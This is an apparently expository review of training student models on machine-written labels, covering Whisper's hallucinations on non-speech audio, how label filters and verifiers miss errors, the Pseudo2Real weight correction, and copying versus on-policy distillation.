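Zolkepli ran five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Three are OpenAI's own. The company Mesolitica trained the other two further on Malay, and included non-speech audio in the training data. The table shows how often each version wrote words.

| Model | Silence, 42 clips | Music, 600 clips | Other sounds, 1,168 clips |
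|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% |

If a lone full stop counts as an error, all three OpenAI models failed on every clip. The "silence" is faint background noise. Each of the 42 clips accounts for 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may contain singing, so the figures for other sounds are the most reliable.

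Other researchers find different rates. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) reports hallucinations in 40.3% of 301,317 runs, not counting outputs that were only punctuation. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports 86.9% for large-v3. The studies use different sounds, and Zolkepli also switched off a safeguard that retries doubtful transcripts, so none of these figures is a general rate for Whisper.

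This happens because the decoder predicts each word from the sound and the words so far, much as a language model continues a text. When the sound carries little information, the decoder relies mostly on the text it learned in training and produces a fluent sentence such as "thank you for watching".

These errors often recur. Barański and colleagues counted 41,231 different false transcripts. Only 1,270 of them appeared more than once, but those accounted for 67% of all hallucinations. A student trained on unfiltered transcripts could therefore learn the repeated ones. In a small example from Lin and colleagues, a labeller added a spurious "full stop" to the end of transcripts, and its student did the same on a test recording.

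### Do filters remove the examples that teach silence?

Suppose a clip contains only piano music and Whisper transcribes it as "thank you for watching". A filter that recognises the phrase discards the clip, which keeps a false label out of the student's training data but also removes an example that could have taught the student to write nothing. Zolkepli argues that such filtering "deletes the evidence while leaving the behaviour in place", because the student trains only on audio that Whisper handled well.

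Segmentation has a similar effect, since developers cut speech datasets to the parts where people talk. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted two kinds of failure: words where a speech detector found no speech, and runs of six or more repeated word fragments. The failure rate was 0.41% on GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos cut to speech, and 54.70% on AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but isn't cut to speech.

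This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of segmentation, because AudioSet covers sounds of every kind and many of its clips never contained speech. Running Whisper on the parts of the GigaSpeech recordings that segmentation left out would be a more direct test. The figures do show that ordinary speech datasets contain very few of these failures.

They also suggest that the filter is not the main cause in Distil-Whisper's case. Four of the model's training sources, which supply more than 70% of its hours, are on Zolkepli's list, and the highest failure rate among them is 2.94%, for meeting recordings. Yet a 10% limit discards 45% of the data, so most of what it removes must be something other than these failures. Examples of silence were already scarce when the team chose its datasets.

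Audio that a filter removes can also be useful for training. Sekoyan and colleagues took the non-speech audio in Canary's training data from material that the Granary pipeline had filtered out, so audio that Whisper had failed on was used to train Canary to output no text when there is no speech.

### Did the students inherit the problem?

Zolkepli says that Whisper's students inherit the habit, and names Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper, Canary and Parakeet, but none of these is among the five models measured. The claim is an inference from how developers built them.

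A student model could inherit Whisper's tendency to hallucinate through its weights or its labels. Distil-Whisper contains Whisper's encoder and began with two of Whisper's decoder layers, so it could have inherited the tendency through the weights. Canary has none of Whisper's weights and could inherit it only through labels. If the filters removed every false sentence and Canary still hallucinated over music, the cause would be a lack of silent examples, which is a fault in the training data but not an inherited error.

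Distil-Whisper's own results point the other way. Gandhi and colleagues compared it with its labeller on four sets of long English recordings:

| Measure | Whisper large-v2 | Distil-Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated five-word sequences | 23,792 | 18,503 |
| Added words | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong words | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Missing words | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Word error rate | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The student repeated itself less and added fewer words than large-v2, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it hallucinates less. This is evidence against the idea that students simply copy Whisper's hallucinations, but it doesn't cover music or silence, because the recordings are of financial meetings, podcasts and a television show, in which people talk most of the time. The added words also include ordinary mishearings. The team cut the recordings into overlapping chunks for both models, but large-v2 does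 better with its usual method of working through a recording in order, which lowered its word error rate to 10.4%.

In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025) tested both Whisper and Distil-Whisper on audio without speech, taken from recordings of African parliaments. Whisper large-v3 had an error score of 41.9, and a later version of Distil-Whisper, 3.5, had 43.3. The similarity is not good evidence of inheritance, because commercial recognisers from Amazon and Microsoft scored about the same, at 43.5 and 44.3. The scores are also hard to interpret, since word error rate divides by the number of words spoken, which should be zero here. All the researchers work for Intron Health, whose own recogniser had a perfect score.

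Hallucination rates alone cannot show whether a model inherited its hallucinations from Whisper. *Less is More* (2024), which introduced the first Canary model, reports how many characters recognisers output per minute of non-speech audio. Whisper large-v3 produced 114.8, Canary 95.6, and Canary trained with added noise 70.8. A model can therefore output nearly as much false text as Whisper for reasons unrelated to Whisper. Evidence of inheritance would be stronger if a student produced the same false phrases as Whisper on the same clips, and did so more often than a comparable model never trained on Whisper's text.

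The parts that Distil-Whisper copied from Whisper large-v2 may already contain the information needed to recognise when to output no text. Aparin and colleagues found that activity inside Whisper's encoder differs measurably between clips that lead to hallucinations and clips that don't. Adjusting that activity, without retraining the model, cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%. They didn't test large-v2, but if its encoder is similar, Distil-Whisper mainly lacks training examples of when to output no text.

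### Teaching silence without losing speech

One remedy is to add clips without speech to the training data and label them as empty. The Malay version of turbo trained on such clips was by far the least likely of Zolkepli's five models to write text when there was no speech, but it also wrote nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. On a test of short phrases in 83 languages, it recovered 41.1%, compared with 68.0% for the turbo model it came from.

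Zolkepli's explanation is that the model learned a general preference for writing nothing and did not learn to detect speech. The loss function makes this plausible. If a model can't distinguish faint speech from noise, and 77% of such clips have an empty label, then the most probable transcript is empty for all of them, including those that contain speech.

But the Malay models differ from OpenAI's in other ways. The Malay version of large-v2 recovered even fewer phrases, 31.3%, although it wrote words on 76% of the clips of other sounds. After training on Malay, both models also became very inaccurate in most of the languages tested, which could explain many of the lost phrases.

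A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Zolkepli merged lists of known hallucinations, including those NVIDIA uses to filter Granary, into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. He then used a speech synthesiser to read out the phrases that had occurred at least twice, and labelled each clip with its phrase. A model trained on them gets examples of leaving out "thank you for watching" over music and of writing it when a person says it.

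Zolkepli then trained Whisper large-v3 further in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 of these clips. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the clips produced words for fewer real recordings that contained no speech, and in 32 it recovered more spoken phrases. The typical improvement was 12 percentage points on the first measure and 19 on the second.

The table shows two of the pairs. They differ in the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that the training changes. The last column gives the average character error rate over 58 languages.

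| Model | Words on clips without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate | Multilingual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Large adapter, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Large adapter, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Small adapter, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
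| Small adapter, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |

Zolkepli names the large adapter trained with spoken phrases as the best model. It wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%. But it belongs to one of the two pairs in which adding spoken phrases made the model write words more often when there was no speech, and its English error rate is just above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for practical use. Among the models trained with spoken phrases that stay within that limit, the small adapter in the last row wrote words least often when there was no speech, but it still did so on 61.1% of the real clips without speech.

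The experiment shows that adding speech to the silent clips helps, but not that these particular phrases matter, because adding them also reduced the share of empty labels from 77% to 47%. The same number of ordinary sentences in many languages might have worked equally well, but Zolkepli did not test this. The test of recovered phrases also uses synthetic speech, which favours models trained on it.

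The experiment also did not reproduce the 58% failure on repeated speech. None of the 66 models deleted more than 0.6% of those clips, with or without the spoken phrases. All the models had trained on 2,514 examples of repeated speech, which may have protected them.

All 66 models are altered copies of Whisper. Zolkepli wants developers to correct the labeller before anyone trains on its transcripts, but nobody has yet tested whether a student trained on transcripts from a corrected Whisper hallucinates less.

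### Missing words

A labeller can also leave out spoken words. The student then learns to skip that part of the recording, just as it would learn a wrong word. Omissions are harder to notice than hallucinations because the transcript still reads well, and a list of known false phrases can't catch them.

Comparing the output with an existing transcript catches missing words, since they count towards the word error rate. This may be why Distil-Whisper misses no more words than Whisper. Without such a transcript, developers can look for clips with too few words for their length. Thorbecke and colleagues discarded clips with fewer than one word per second. A rule like this can catch a missing paragraph, but not a single missing word such as "not", which could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

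The risk grows when a model labels its own training data. *Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) studies USR, a recogniser that learns from sound and lip movements. Its labeller is a running average of the student's weights, which can lead to the confirmation bias described earlier.

USR transcribes each recording in two ways. One part, known as CTC, predicts text for every short slice of the recording and merges the repeats, which ties the text to the timing of the sound. The other is a decoder like Whisper's, which writes one fragment after another and can lose track of its position in the recording or stop early. Human-labelled clips lasted at most about 6 seconds, but unlabelled clips lasted up to 24, and the decoder's error rate rose sharply on recordings longer than those it was trained on.

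In the new version, the labeller's decoder predicts each next fragment from its own earlier output in only about half of the training steps, and from the CTC text in the other half. The student learns from both. The word error rate on LibriSpeech fell from 25.3% to 15.4%. This rate counts missing, wrong and added words together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer omissions.

### Who is affected

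*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that Whisper invented text more often for people who paused longer. The study used more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. According to the summary in Zolkepli's paper, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

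One per cent is far below the rates for music and silence, because these clips contain speech. It still comes to roughly 130 false passages, about 50 of them harmful. A doctor or employer who reads only the transcript can't tell which sentences are invented.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that several Whisper models hallucinate more as recordings become less like LibriSpeech's audiobooks, so hallucinations are also more likely for people with unfamiliar accents, noisy surroundings or spontaneous speech. Ashungafac and colleagues report that Whisper large-v3 has a word error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech but 31.8% on Nigerian medical conversations and 73.1% on recordings rich in African names. Distil-Whisper's rates are similar, at 2.4%, 30.4% and 68.2%. These figures include all types of error, not only hallucinations.

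The remedies can harm some of the same people. Every model in Zolkepli's experiment was less accurate than the original Whisper on the test of 58 languages, though most kept their accuracy in English. A model that has learned to output nothing more often may also drop the words of someone who speaks quietly or hesitantly. A person with aphasia may say less than one word per second, so a filter that discards such clips as faulty leaves the student with fewer examples of speech like theirs.

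## Filtering the labels and correcting what filters miss

Distil-Whisper could check Whisper's transcripts against existing ones, but most new pictures and recordings have no earlier label to compare against. A filter for these has to rely on other evidence, and each kind of evidence fails to reveal certain errors.

| Filter | What it measures | Errors it tends to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How closely a separate model matches the text to the input | Wrong details in a caption that is right overall |
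| Confidence | The probability that the labeller gave to its own words | Mistakes that the labeller makes confidently |
| Agreement | Whether several models write the same label | Mistakes that all of them make |
| Verification | Whether a model that receives both the input and the label accepts the label | Mistakes that the verifying model would make too |

### Similarity between the input and the text

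CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers and a caption into another list of the same length. CLIPScore, the usual similarity score for images, comes from the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (image · text) / (|image| × |text|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so the largest possible value is 1. The filter keeps a pair if its similarity is above a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures with text. The developers of DataComp, a similar collection, kept the top 30% of pairs.

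CLIP's image-text similarity score can usually detect web text that has nothing to do with its picture. Developers also use the score on model-written captions, and *BlendFusion* (2026) describes it as an optional filter for captions by Qwen3-VL. But modern captioners rarely describe the wrong scene and more often get one detail wrong, such as the colour of a dog's ears.

*AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda et al., 2025) tested whether models can spot such errors. People checked about 89,000 sentences, mostly from six captioning models, and found 17% of them wrong. The researchers then measured how often a model scored a correct sentence above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, reached 52.9%, and TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to understand how words combine, reached 50.7%. GPT-5, which gave each sentence a score from 0 to 100, reached 81.2%.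 A filter based on a CLIP-like model would therefore discard sentences with a wrong detail only slightly more often than correct ones.

CLAP does the same job for sound, and its scores also correlate poorly with listeners' ratings. *Human-CLAP* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.28 between people's ratings of 2,405 audio-text pairs and scores from LAION-CLAP, a widely used version. (A correlation of 1 would mean both ranked the pairs in the same order.) *SonicCaps* (2026) found a correlation of 0.03 for a different set of captions.

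CLAP does better when it compares two captions for the same recording. In *BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), LAION-CLAP chose between captions that people had already compared, and scored 68.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy. It scored 82.9 when one caption was a copy of the other with a noun replaced. The new nouns differed clearly in meaning from the originals, so they were probably easier to detect than most real hallucinations.

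A filter can look accurate because most labels are right. For *FusionAudio-1.2M*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) had people check 300 model-written audio captions, 7% of which contained notable hallucinations. The researchers then chose the CLAP threshold that best matched these judgments. The resulting filter agreed with people on 88.3% of the captions, but a filter that kept every caption would have agreed on 93%.

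The filter discarded 7.3% of captions. If that rate applies to the checked sample, it discarded about 22 captions there, about 4 of them bad and 18 good. It kept about 17 of the sample's 21 bad captions.

### Whose pictures a similarity filter discards

Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million web images and compared the data before and after. In a random sample, 35.5% of captions were in English. The filter kept 48% of the English captions but only 30% of captions overall, so English would make up about 57% of the filtered data. The filter scores captions with CLIP, which learned from English text, so a Thai caption may score low because CLIP handles Thai poorly, not because the caption is inaccurate.

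Pictures whose text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than pictures whose text used other identity terms. Among pictures where software detected a single face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already scarce lose a larger share of their pictures.

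These figures don't prove that the filter was wrong about any particular picture, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse descriptions. The software that guessed gender from the faces also makes mistakes. Whatever the cause, the student trains on fewer examples of these groups. The paper introducing *LAION-5B* (2022), a collection of 5 billion pictures made with the same kind of filter, had already warned that CLIP might pass on its biases in this way.

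A captioner that writes only in English removes the difference between languages, but a similar problem could remain. If the name of a regional dish was rare in CLIP's training data, CLIP may score a correct caption that names the dish lower than one that just uses the word "food".

A similarity model can also have training in common with the labeller. *AuditoryHuM* (Zhong, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-Omni to write two-word labels for recordings of places such as streets and parks. A person then relabelled the 1% of clips with the lowest scores from Human-CLAP, a version of CLAP fine-tuned on human judgments. The table shows the average similarity of the old and new labels on three datasets.

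| Dataset | Human-CLAP: model's label → person's label | LAION-CLAP: model's label → person's label |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.10 |
| AHEAD-DS | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| TAU 2019 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.11 |

LAION-CLAP barely distinguished the person's labels from the model's. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which included many machine-written labels. However, their choice of clips exaggerates the contrast with Human-CLAP. They picked clips whose old labels Human-CLAP had scored badly, so it would have scored almost any new label higher.

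The method saves time. On ADVANCE, the scores levelled off after one person had relabelled 200 clips, which took 1.1 hours, compared with an estimated 28.2 hours for the whole dataset. But that person never sees wrong labels that have high similarity scores.

### The labeller's confidence

A speech recogniser gives a probability to each word fragment it writes, so developers can calculate its confidence without another model:

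confidence = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, audio)

Here n is the number of fragments in the transcript. The filter discards transcripts whose average is too low. This can catch a transcript in which the recogniser gave several words similar probabilities, but a transcript with a recurring mistake may score as highly as a correct one.

Confidence filtering can also make the student worse by removing useful data. *StreamHear* (2026) tested it on recordings of companies' earnings calls, using a labeller already adapted to such speech. The student's word error rate was 6.92% when trained on the quarter of the transcripts with the highest confidence, 6.83% with half, 6.72% with three quarters and 6.63% with all of them. The labels were accurate enough that the extra data helped more than its errors hurt.

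A filter may remove too little when the labels are poorer. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026) tested two recognisers on two collections of police recordings. Confidence filtering removed less than two hours of audio in each experiment and did not significantly improve on unfiltered labels. Filtering with a language model that judged the transcripts removed more data and left the fewest errors. Students trained on the remaining data were significantly better in three of the four cases, but still worse than students trained with an ideal filter.

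### Agreement between models

If two recognisers each get a name wrong in 10% of recordings, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of recordings. Discarding the recordings on which they disagree therefore removes nearly all the errors. But if both have learned the same misspelling, they will agree and the filter will keep it.

*Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering* (2025) filters transcripts using the average difference, counted in characters, between the outputs of three recognisers with different designs. The paper also tests a simpler rule, which keeps only segments that mention a named person, organisation or place. In a 100-hour sample of telephone calls, the segments this rule kept had more accurate transcripts, but the rule also discards ordinary conversation in which nobody mentions a name.

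The three models that vote on transcripts in *Typhoon ASR Real-time* (2026), a Thai speech recogniser, are much more closely related, since all are Thai versions of Whisper-Large. If at least two produce the same transcript, that transcript goes on to a further check. If all three differ, the pipeline uses the transcript from one particular model. The vote can remove mistakes that one model picked up in its Thai training, but not mistakes that all three inherited from Whisper, because the models agree on them.

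### AI verifiers in SAM 3

A verifier is a model that receives the input and the proposed label and decides whether to accept it. Meta used verifiers on a very large scale for SAM 3, a model that finds every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and marks its outline. The marked area is called a mask. As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe it, the labelling process has four steps:

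1. A model proposes phrases for a picture, including some for objects that aren't there.
2. An earlier version of SAM 3 draws masks for each phrase.
3. One check accepts or rejects each mask, and a second asks whether the accepted masks cover every matching object.
4. If any objects are missing, a person adds or corrects their masks.

People first did both checks on 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases. The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to reproduce those decisions. They tested these verifiers on examples that several people had checked, holding out one person's answer and treating the majority of the others as correct. The verifier agreed with the majority on 77.7% of masks, while the held-out person agreed on 75.0%. On the second check, for missing objects, the verifier agreed with the majority 81.1% of the time and the person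 81.8%. The verifiers are therefore about as reliable as one trained annotator.

Labelling one phrase took 90 seconds when people drew everything themselves, 50 seconds when they checked and corrected SAM 3's masks, and 23 seconds when AI verifiers did the checking. Most phrases named something that wasn't in the picture, and the verifiers cut the time for these from 30 seconds to 6.

The team also measured the effect on a student. They collected pictures of food and drink, which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on, and made three versions of the labels. The first contained SAM 3's unchecked masks, the second contained masks cleaned by the AI verifiers, and the third contained masks that people had checked and corrected. The unchecked masks helped the student only a little. With enough data, the masks cleaned by verifiers helped about as much as those corrected by people, as long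 as the student also trained on an equal amount of older, high-quality data.

Without the older data, the student trained on human-corrected masks stayed clearly ahead. Carion and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to objects that SAM 3 had missed. A verifier can reject a picture with a missing mask but can't add the mask.

SAM 3's developers also turned some of its failures into training examples. If an earlier version marked a tabby cat in a picture that contained only a Siamese, the team could keep the picture with the phrase "tabby cat" and an empty label. Adding more of these examples made SAM 3 better at recognising when an object is absent. Speech filters, by contrast, often discard the clips on which Whisper hallucinates, as Zolkepli points out.

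Few teams could copy the whole method, because the final stage of training the verifiers used around 10 million examples with human decisions. For a new subject, the check on individual masks usually worked without further training, but the check for missing objects needed a few thousand more human decisions to perform as well as people.

### When the filter is related to the labeller

Most teams instead filter with an existing model, which may come from the same family as the labeller. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025), for example, writes captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and filters them with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which was trained on scores from GPT-5.

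In an invented example, a labeller writes 1,000 captions, of which 200 are wrong. A filter unrelated to the labeller catches 80% of the wrong captions and rejects 5% of the right ones. A filter related to the labeller is just as good in general, but it would make 150 of the 200 errors itself, and it catches only 10% of those 150.

| | Unrelated filter | Related filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions caught | 160 | 55 (15 shared, 40 others) |
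| Right captions rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Captions kept | 800 | 905 |
| Wrong captions among those kept | 40 (5%) | 145 (16%) |
| Shared errors among those kept | 30 | 135 |

With the related filter, 135 of the 145 remaining errors (93%) are shared. The filter barely reduces the proportion of captions with shared errors, from 15% to 14.9%. It also rejects only 95 captions, compared with 200 for the unrelated filter, which could make the original labels look good.

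The difference matters even more if the shared errors follow a pattern. Suppose that in all 150 the labeller wrongly mentions a handbag in a picture of a bus, and that the other 100 bus pictures have correct captions. Before filtering, 60% of the bus captions mention a handbag. The related filter lowers this to 59%, so a student that outputs the most probable label still gets every bus picture wrong. The unrelated filter lowers it to 24%, so the student gets them all right.

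Real models show a less extreme weakness of this kind. In Saito and colleagues' test, the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4 was better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 at spotting errors from seven of the eight models that had produced the captions or pictures. The exception was Llama-4's own captions, on which Llama-4 scored 59.9% and Qwen-2.5 scored 66.0%.

Adding an unrelated model usually helps. Averaging the scores of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini gave 86.0% on captions from ShareGPT4V, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5-mini alone. But on captions written by Llama-4, the average did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone, at 72.3% compared with 73.0%.

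A related filter can still be better than none. *VisionFoundry* (2026) trained a Qwen model on artificial pictures with questions and answers, and in one experiment the same Qwen model had checked the examples. The student improved on all five tests of visual perception. But scores can improve overall even when some shared errors get through the filter, and the experiment did not count those errors.

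### Pseudo2Real

A filter can only remove labels, and if a labeller misunderstands an accent consistently, discarding its mistakes may leave few examples of that accent. Lin and colleagues' method, Pseudo2Real, corrects the trained student instead. It requires some speech with true transcripts, called the source, but none for the new accents, called the target. The method has four steps:

1. Train one copy of a speech recogniser on the source recordings with their true transcripts.
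2. Train a second copy, starting from the same weights, on the same recordings with pseudo-labels.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. The result, τ, estimates how training on pseudo-labels shifts the weights away from where true transcripts would have put them.
4. Train a third copy on pseudo-labels for the target accents and add part of τ to its weights.

If θ stands for all the weights of a model, then

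τ = θ(source, true) − θ(source, pseudo)

θ(corrected) = θ(target, pseudo) + λτ

λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one weight is 0.50 after training on true transcripts and 0.40 after training on pseudo-labels. The difference is 0.10, so with λ = 0.3 the method adds 0.03 to the same weight in the third model. Adding such a difference tends to work only if the models started training from the same weights, because they then usually remain similar enough for a change in one to have a similar effect in another. In the experiments, a λ of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best, and larger values soon made the model worse.

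Lin and colleagues split their ten African accents of English into two groups of five, used one group as the source and the other as the target, then swapped them. They trained each Whisper model on labels written by a model of the same size. The table gives the average word error rate over the ten accents.

| Training | Whisper Tiny | Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 106.5% | 54.9% |
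| True transcripts, source accents only | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Pseudo-labels with a confidence filter | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Pseudo-labels rewritten by a language model | 83.8% | 55.6% |
| Pseudo-labels with the weight correction | 57.7% | 45.0% |
| True transcripts, target accents | 62.6% | 41.0% |

The correction reduced Tiny's error rate by 35%. In one example, the labeller had written "as a vif" where a speaker said "survived". A student trained on its labels transcribed "survives" in a new recording as "is a vice", and the correction restored "survives".

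Small improved by only 5%, and its error rate for the Hausa accent rose from 58.2% to 78.0%. The method can thus make recognition much less accurate for one group of speakers while improving the average.

The true transcripts of the source accents can't explain Tiny's improvement by themselves, because a model trained only on them still had an error rate of 88.2%. But no comparison included a single model trained on both those transcripts and the target pseudo-labels. A team with the same data would find this the obvious alternative, and it might provide some of the same benefit.

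### How a corrected model beat one trained on true transcripts

Oddly, the corrected Tiny model (57.7%) did better than the one trained on true transcripts of the target accents (62.6%). The advantage comes from three of the ten accents.

| Accent | Corrected model | True transcripts | Test clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 60.3% | 65.7% | 355 |
| Twi | 45.5% | 88.0% | 58 |
| Idoma | 60.7% | 112.4% | 60 |
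| Average of the other seven | 58.6% | 51.4% | 1,771 |

Every accent counts equally in the overall average, so Twi and Idoma make up a fifth of it despite having very few test clips. Without these two, the model trained on true transcripts does better, at 53.2% against 58.9%.

For Twi, most of the difference comes from added words. The model trained on true transcripts added 670 words that nobody said, compared with 262 for the corrected model, while the numbers of wrong and missing words were similar. Lin and colleagues suggest that the correction carries over some protection against hallucination from the source accents. The model trained on true transcripts may instead have got stuck repeating itself on a few clips, which would have a large effect in such a small test.

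For Whisper Small, the model trained on true transcripts did better on average, and the corrected model beat it only for Igbo. The results therefore don't suggest that corrected pseudo-labels are generally better than human transcripts.

### The need for a similar source

Pseudo2Real assumes that the labeller makes similar mistakes in the source and the target. If the labeller confuses certain vowels only in the target accent, τ contains no correction for it. If it makes the opposite mistake in the source, the correction could increase the error. The developers also have to choose λ using the source, because they have no true target transcripts to test it on.

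Splitting the source into groups of similar speakers can help. When Whisper Large wrote the labels for Small, a single correction left the average error rate for five accents at about 45%. Lin and colleagues then used software to sort the source speakers into eight groups by voice, calculated τ for each group and added the average. This lowered the average error rate to 41.9%. The rate for Hausa fell from 65.3% to 53.9%, slightly below the 55.0% without any correction.

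The test favoured the method because all ten accents come from the same collection of English speech, and the source and target therefore had more in common than audiobooks and emergency calls would. Each correction also drew on more than 21,000 recordings with human transcripts. A team without such transcripts for comparable speech can't calculate τ, and a team with only a few may get a correction that reflects those speakers more than the labeller's errors.

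## Choosing how the student learns, and for how many generations

After filtering the labels, a developer has to decide how the student should learn from the labeller, or teacher. The usual method is copying, in which the student trains on the teacher's filtered answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on every word. If the finished student then labels data for another model, the developer also has to decide how many times to repeat the process.

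### Copying and on-policy distillation

Copying uses the cross-entropy loss, −Σₜ log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the input, such as a picture with a question, y is the teacher's answer and S is the probability that the student gives to each token (a word or part of a word). In on-policy distillation, y is the student's own answer, and training minimises

(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log [ S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

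where n is the number of tokens in the answer, v runs over every token that could come next, and T is the teacher's probability. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher. It is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

A student that only copies good answers gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. If it misreads a bar in a chart, the rest of its answer follows text unlike anything in its training data. On-policy distillation provides feedback in these situations, but the developer can no longer filter out the teacher's bad answers, because the feedback reflects whatever the teacher would write next, good or bad.

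Speech developers already use on-policy distillation. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to combine the abilities of several specialised teachers in one student. In *Data-Efficient On-Policy Distillation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues applied it to a small recogniser with Qwen-ASR as the teacher. The student's word error rate on the easier LibriSpeech test fell from 3.75% to 2.88%, and to 2.45% when it was first trained on the teacher's transcripts of 2,000 hours of speech. The team did not report results for a student trained only on those transcripts, so the extra gain may have come from that first stage of training.

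A more direct comparison suggests a small benefit. In *Reward-Tilted On-Policy Distillation for Acoustic Grounding in Audio-Language Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two students the same kind of feedback on either their own answers or the teacher's. Feedback on their own answers raised the average score on three audio tests by 0.8 points for one student and 1.0 for the other.

### Charts and geometry problems

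Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, compared the two methods with Qwen3-VL-8B as the teacher and the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B as the student. They froze the student's image encoder, so training could change how the student reasoned and wrote but not how it encoded the picture. For copying, they trained the student only on solutions with the right answer.

The team chose two tasks on which the teacher's reliability differs. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the teacher answered 84% correctly and finished 99% of its solutions within the length limit. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, it answered 57% correctly and finished 78%. Unfinished solutions count as wrong because they have no answer. The table gives the students' accuracy on 500 new questions per task, averaged over four runs.

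| Task | Training questions | Copying | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 300 | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| ChartQA | 3,000 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Geometry3K | 300 | 42.0% | 41.9% |
| Geometry3K | 900 | 48.1% | 40.2% |
| Geometry3K | 2,101 | 47.8% | 41.1% |

On ChartQA, on-policy distillation with 300 questions came within 1.4 points of copying with 3,000. Its advantage over copying with the same 300 questions is less certain. The team trained the copying student for the same number of steps regardless of how much data it had, so it went through the 300 questions about 20 times. With fewer steps it reached 81.6%, about one point below on-policy distillation, and that gap could be due to chance. The team chose that number of steps using test results, which slightly favours copying.

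On Geometry3K with 900 problems, the student trained by on-policy distillation scored 7.9 points lower than the copying student. It finished 63% of its solutions, compared with 76% for the copying student, and problems that only one of the two finished account for 6.6 of the 7.9 points. Raising the length limit from 1,536 to 4,096 tokens widened the gap. The copying student's unfinished solutions fell from 120 to 50 out of 500, while the on-policy student's fell only from 186 to 168.

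On-policy distillation also undid what a student had already learned. When Yang and colleagues trained the copying student further with on-policy distillation, the share of solutions it finished fell from 76% to 62%, about the same as for a student that had never copied. During training, the share of finished attempts fell to that level within 40 steps.

### Did the student inherit the failure to finish?

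The further training was the only difference between the student before and after, so on-policy distillation caused the loss. It is less certain that the student picked up the habit from the teacher. One piece of evidence is which problems the students failed to finish:

| Student | Finished, where the teacher also finished (391 problems) | Finished, where the teacher did not (109 problems) |
|---|---|---|
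| Before training | 73% | 35% |
| After copying | 85% | 45% |
| After on-policy distillation | 75% | 20% |

On-policy distillation lowered the rate only on problems that the teacher also failed to finish. We would expect this if the student inherited the teacher's failures, but it could also happen if the student simply wrote longer solutions in general, because solutions to hard problems would reach the length limit first.

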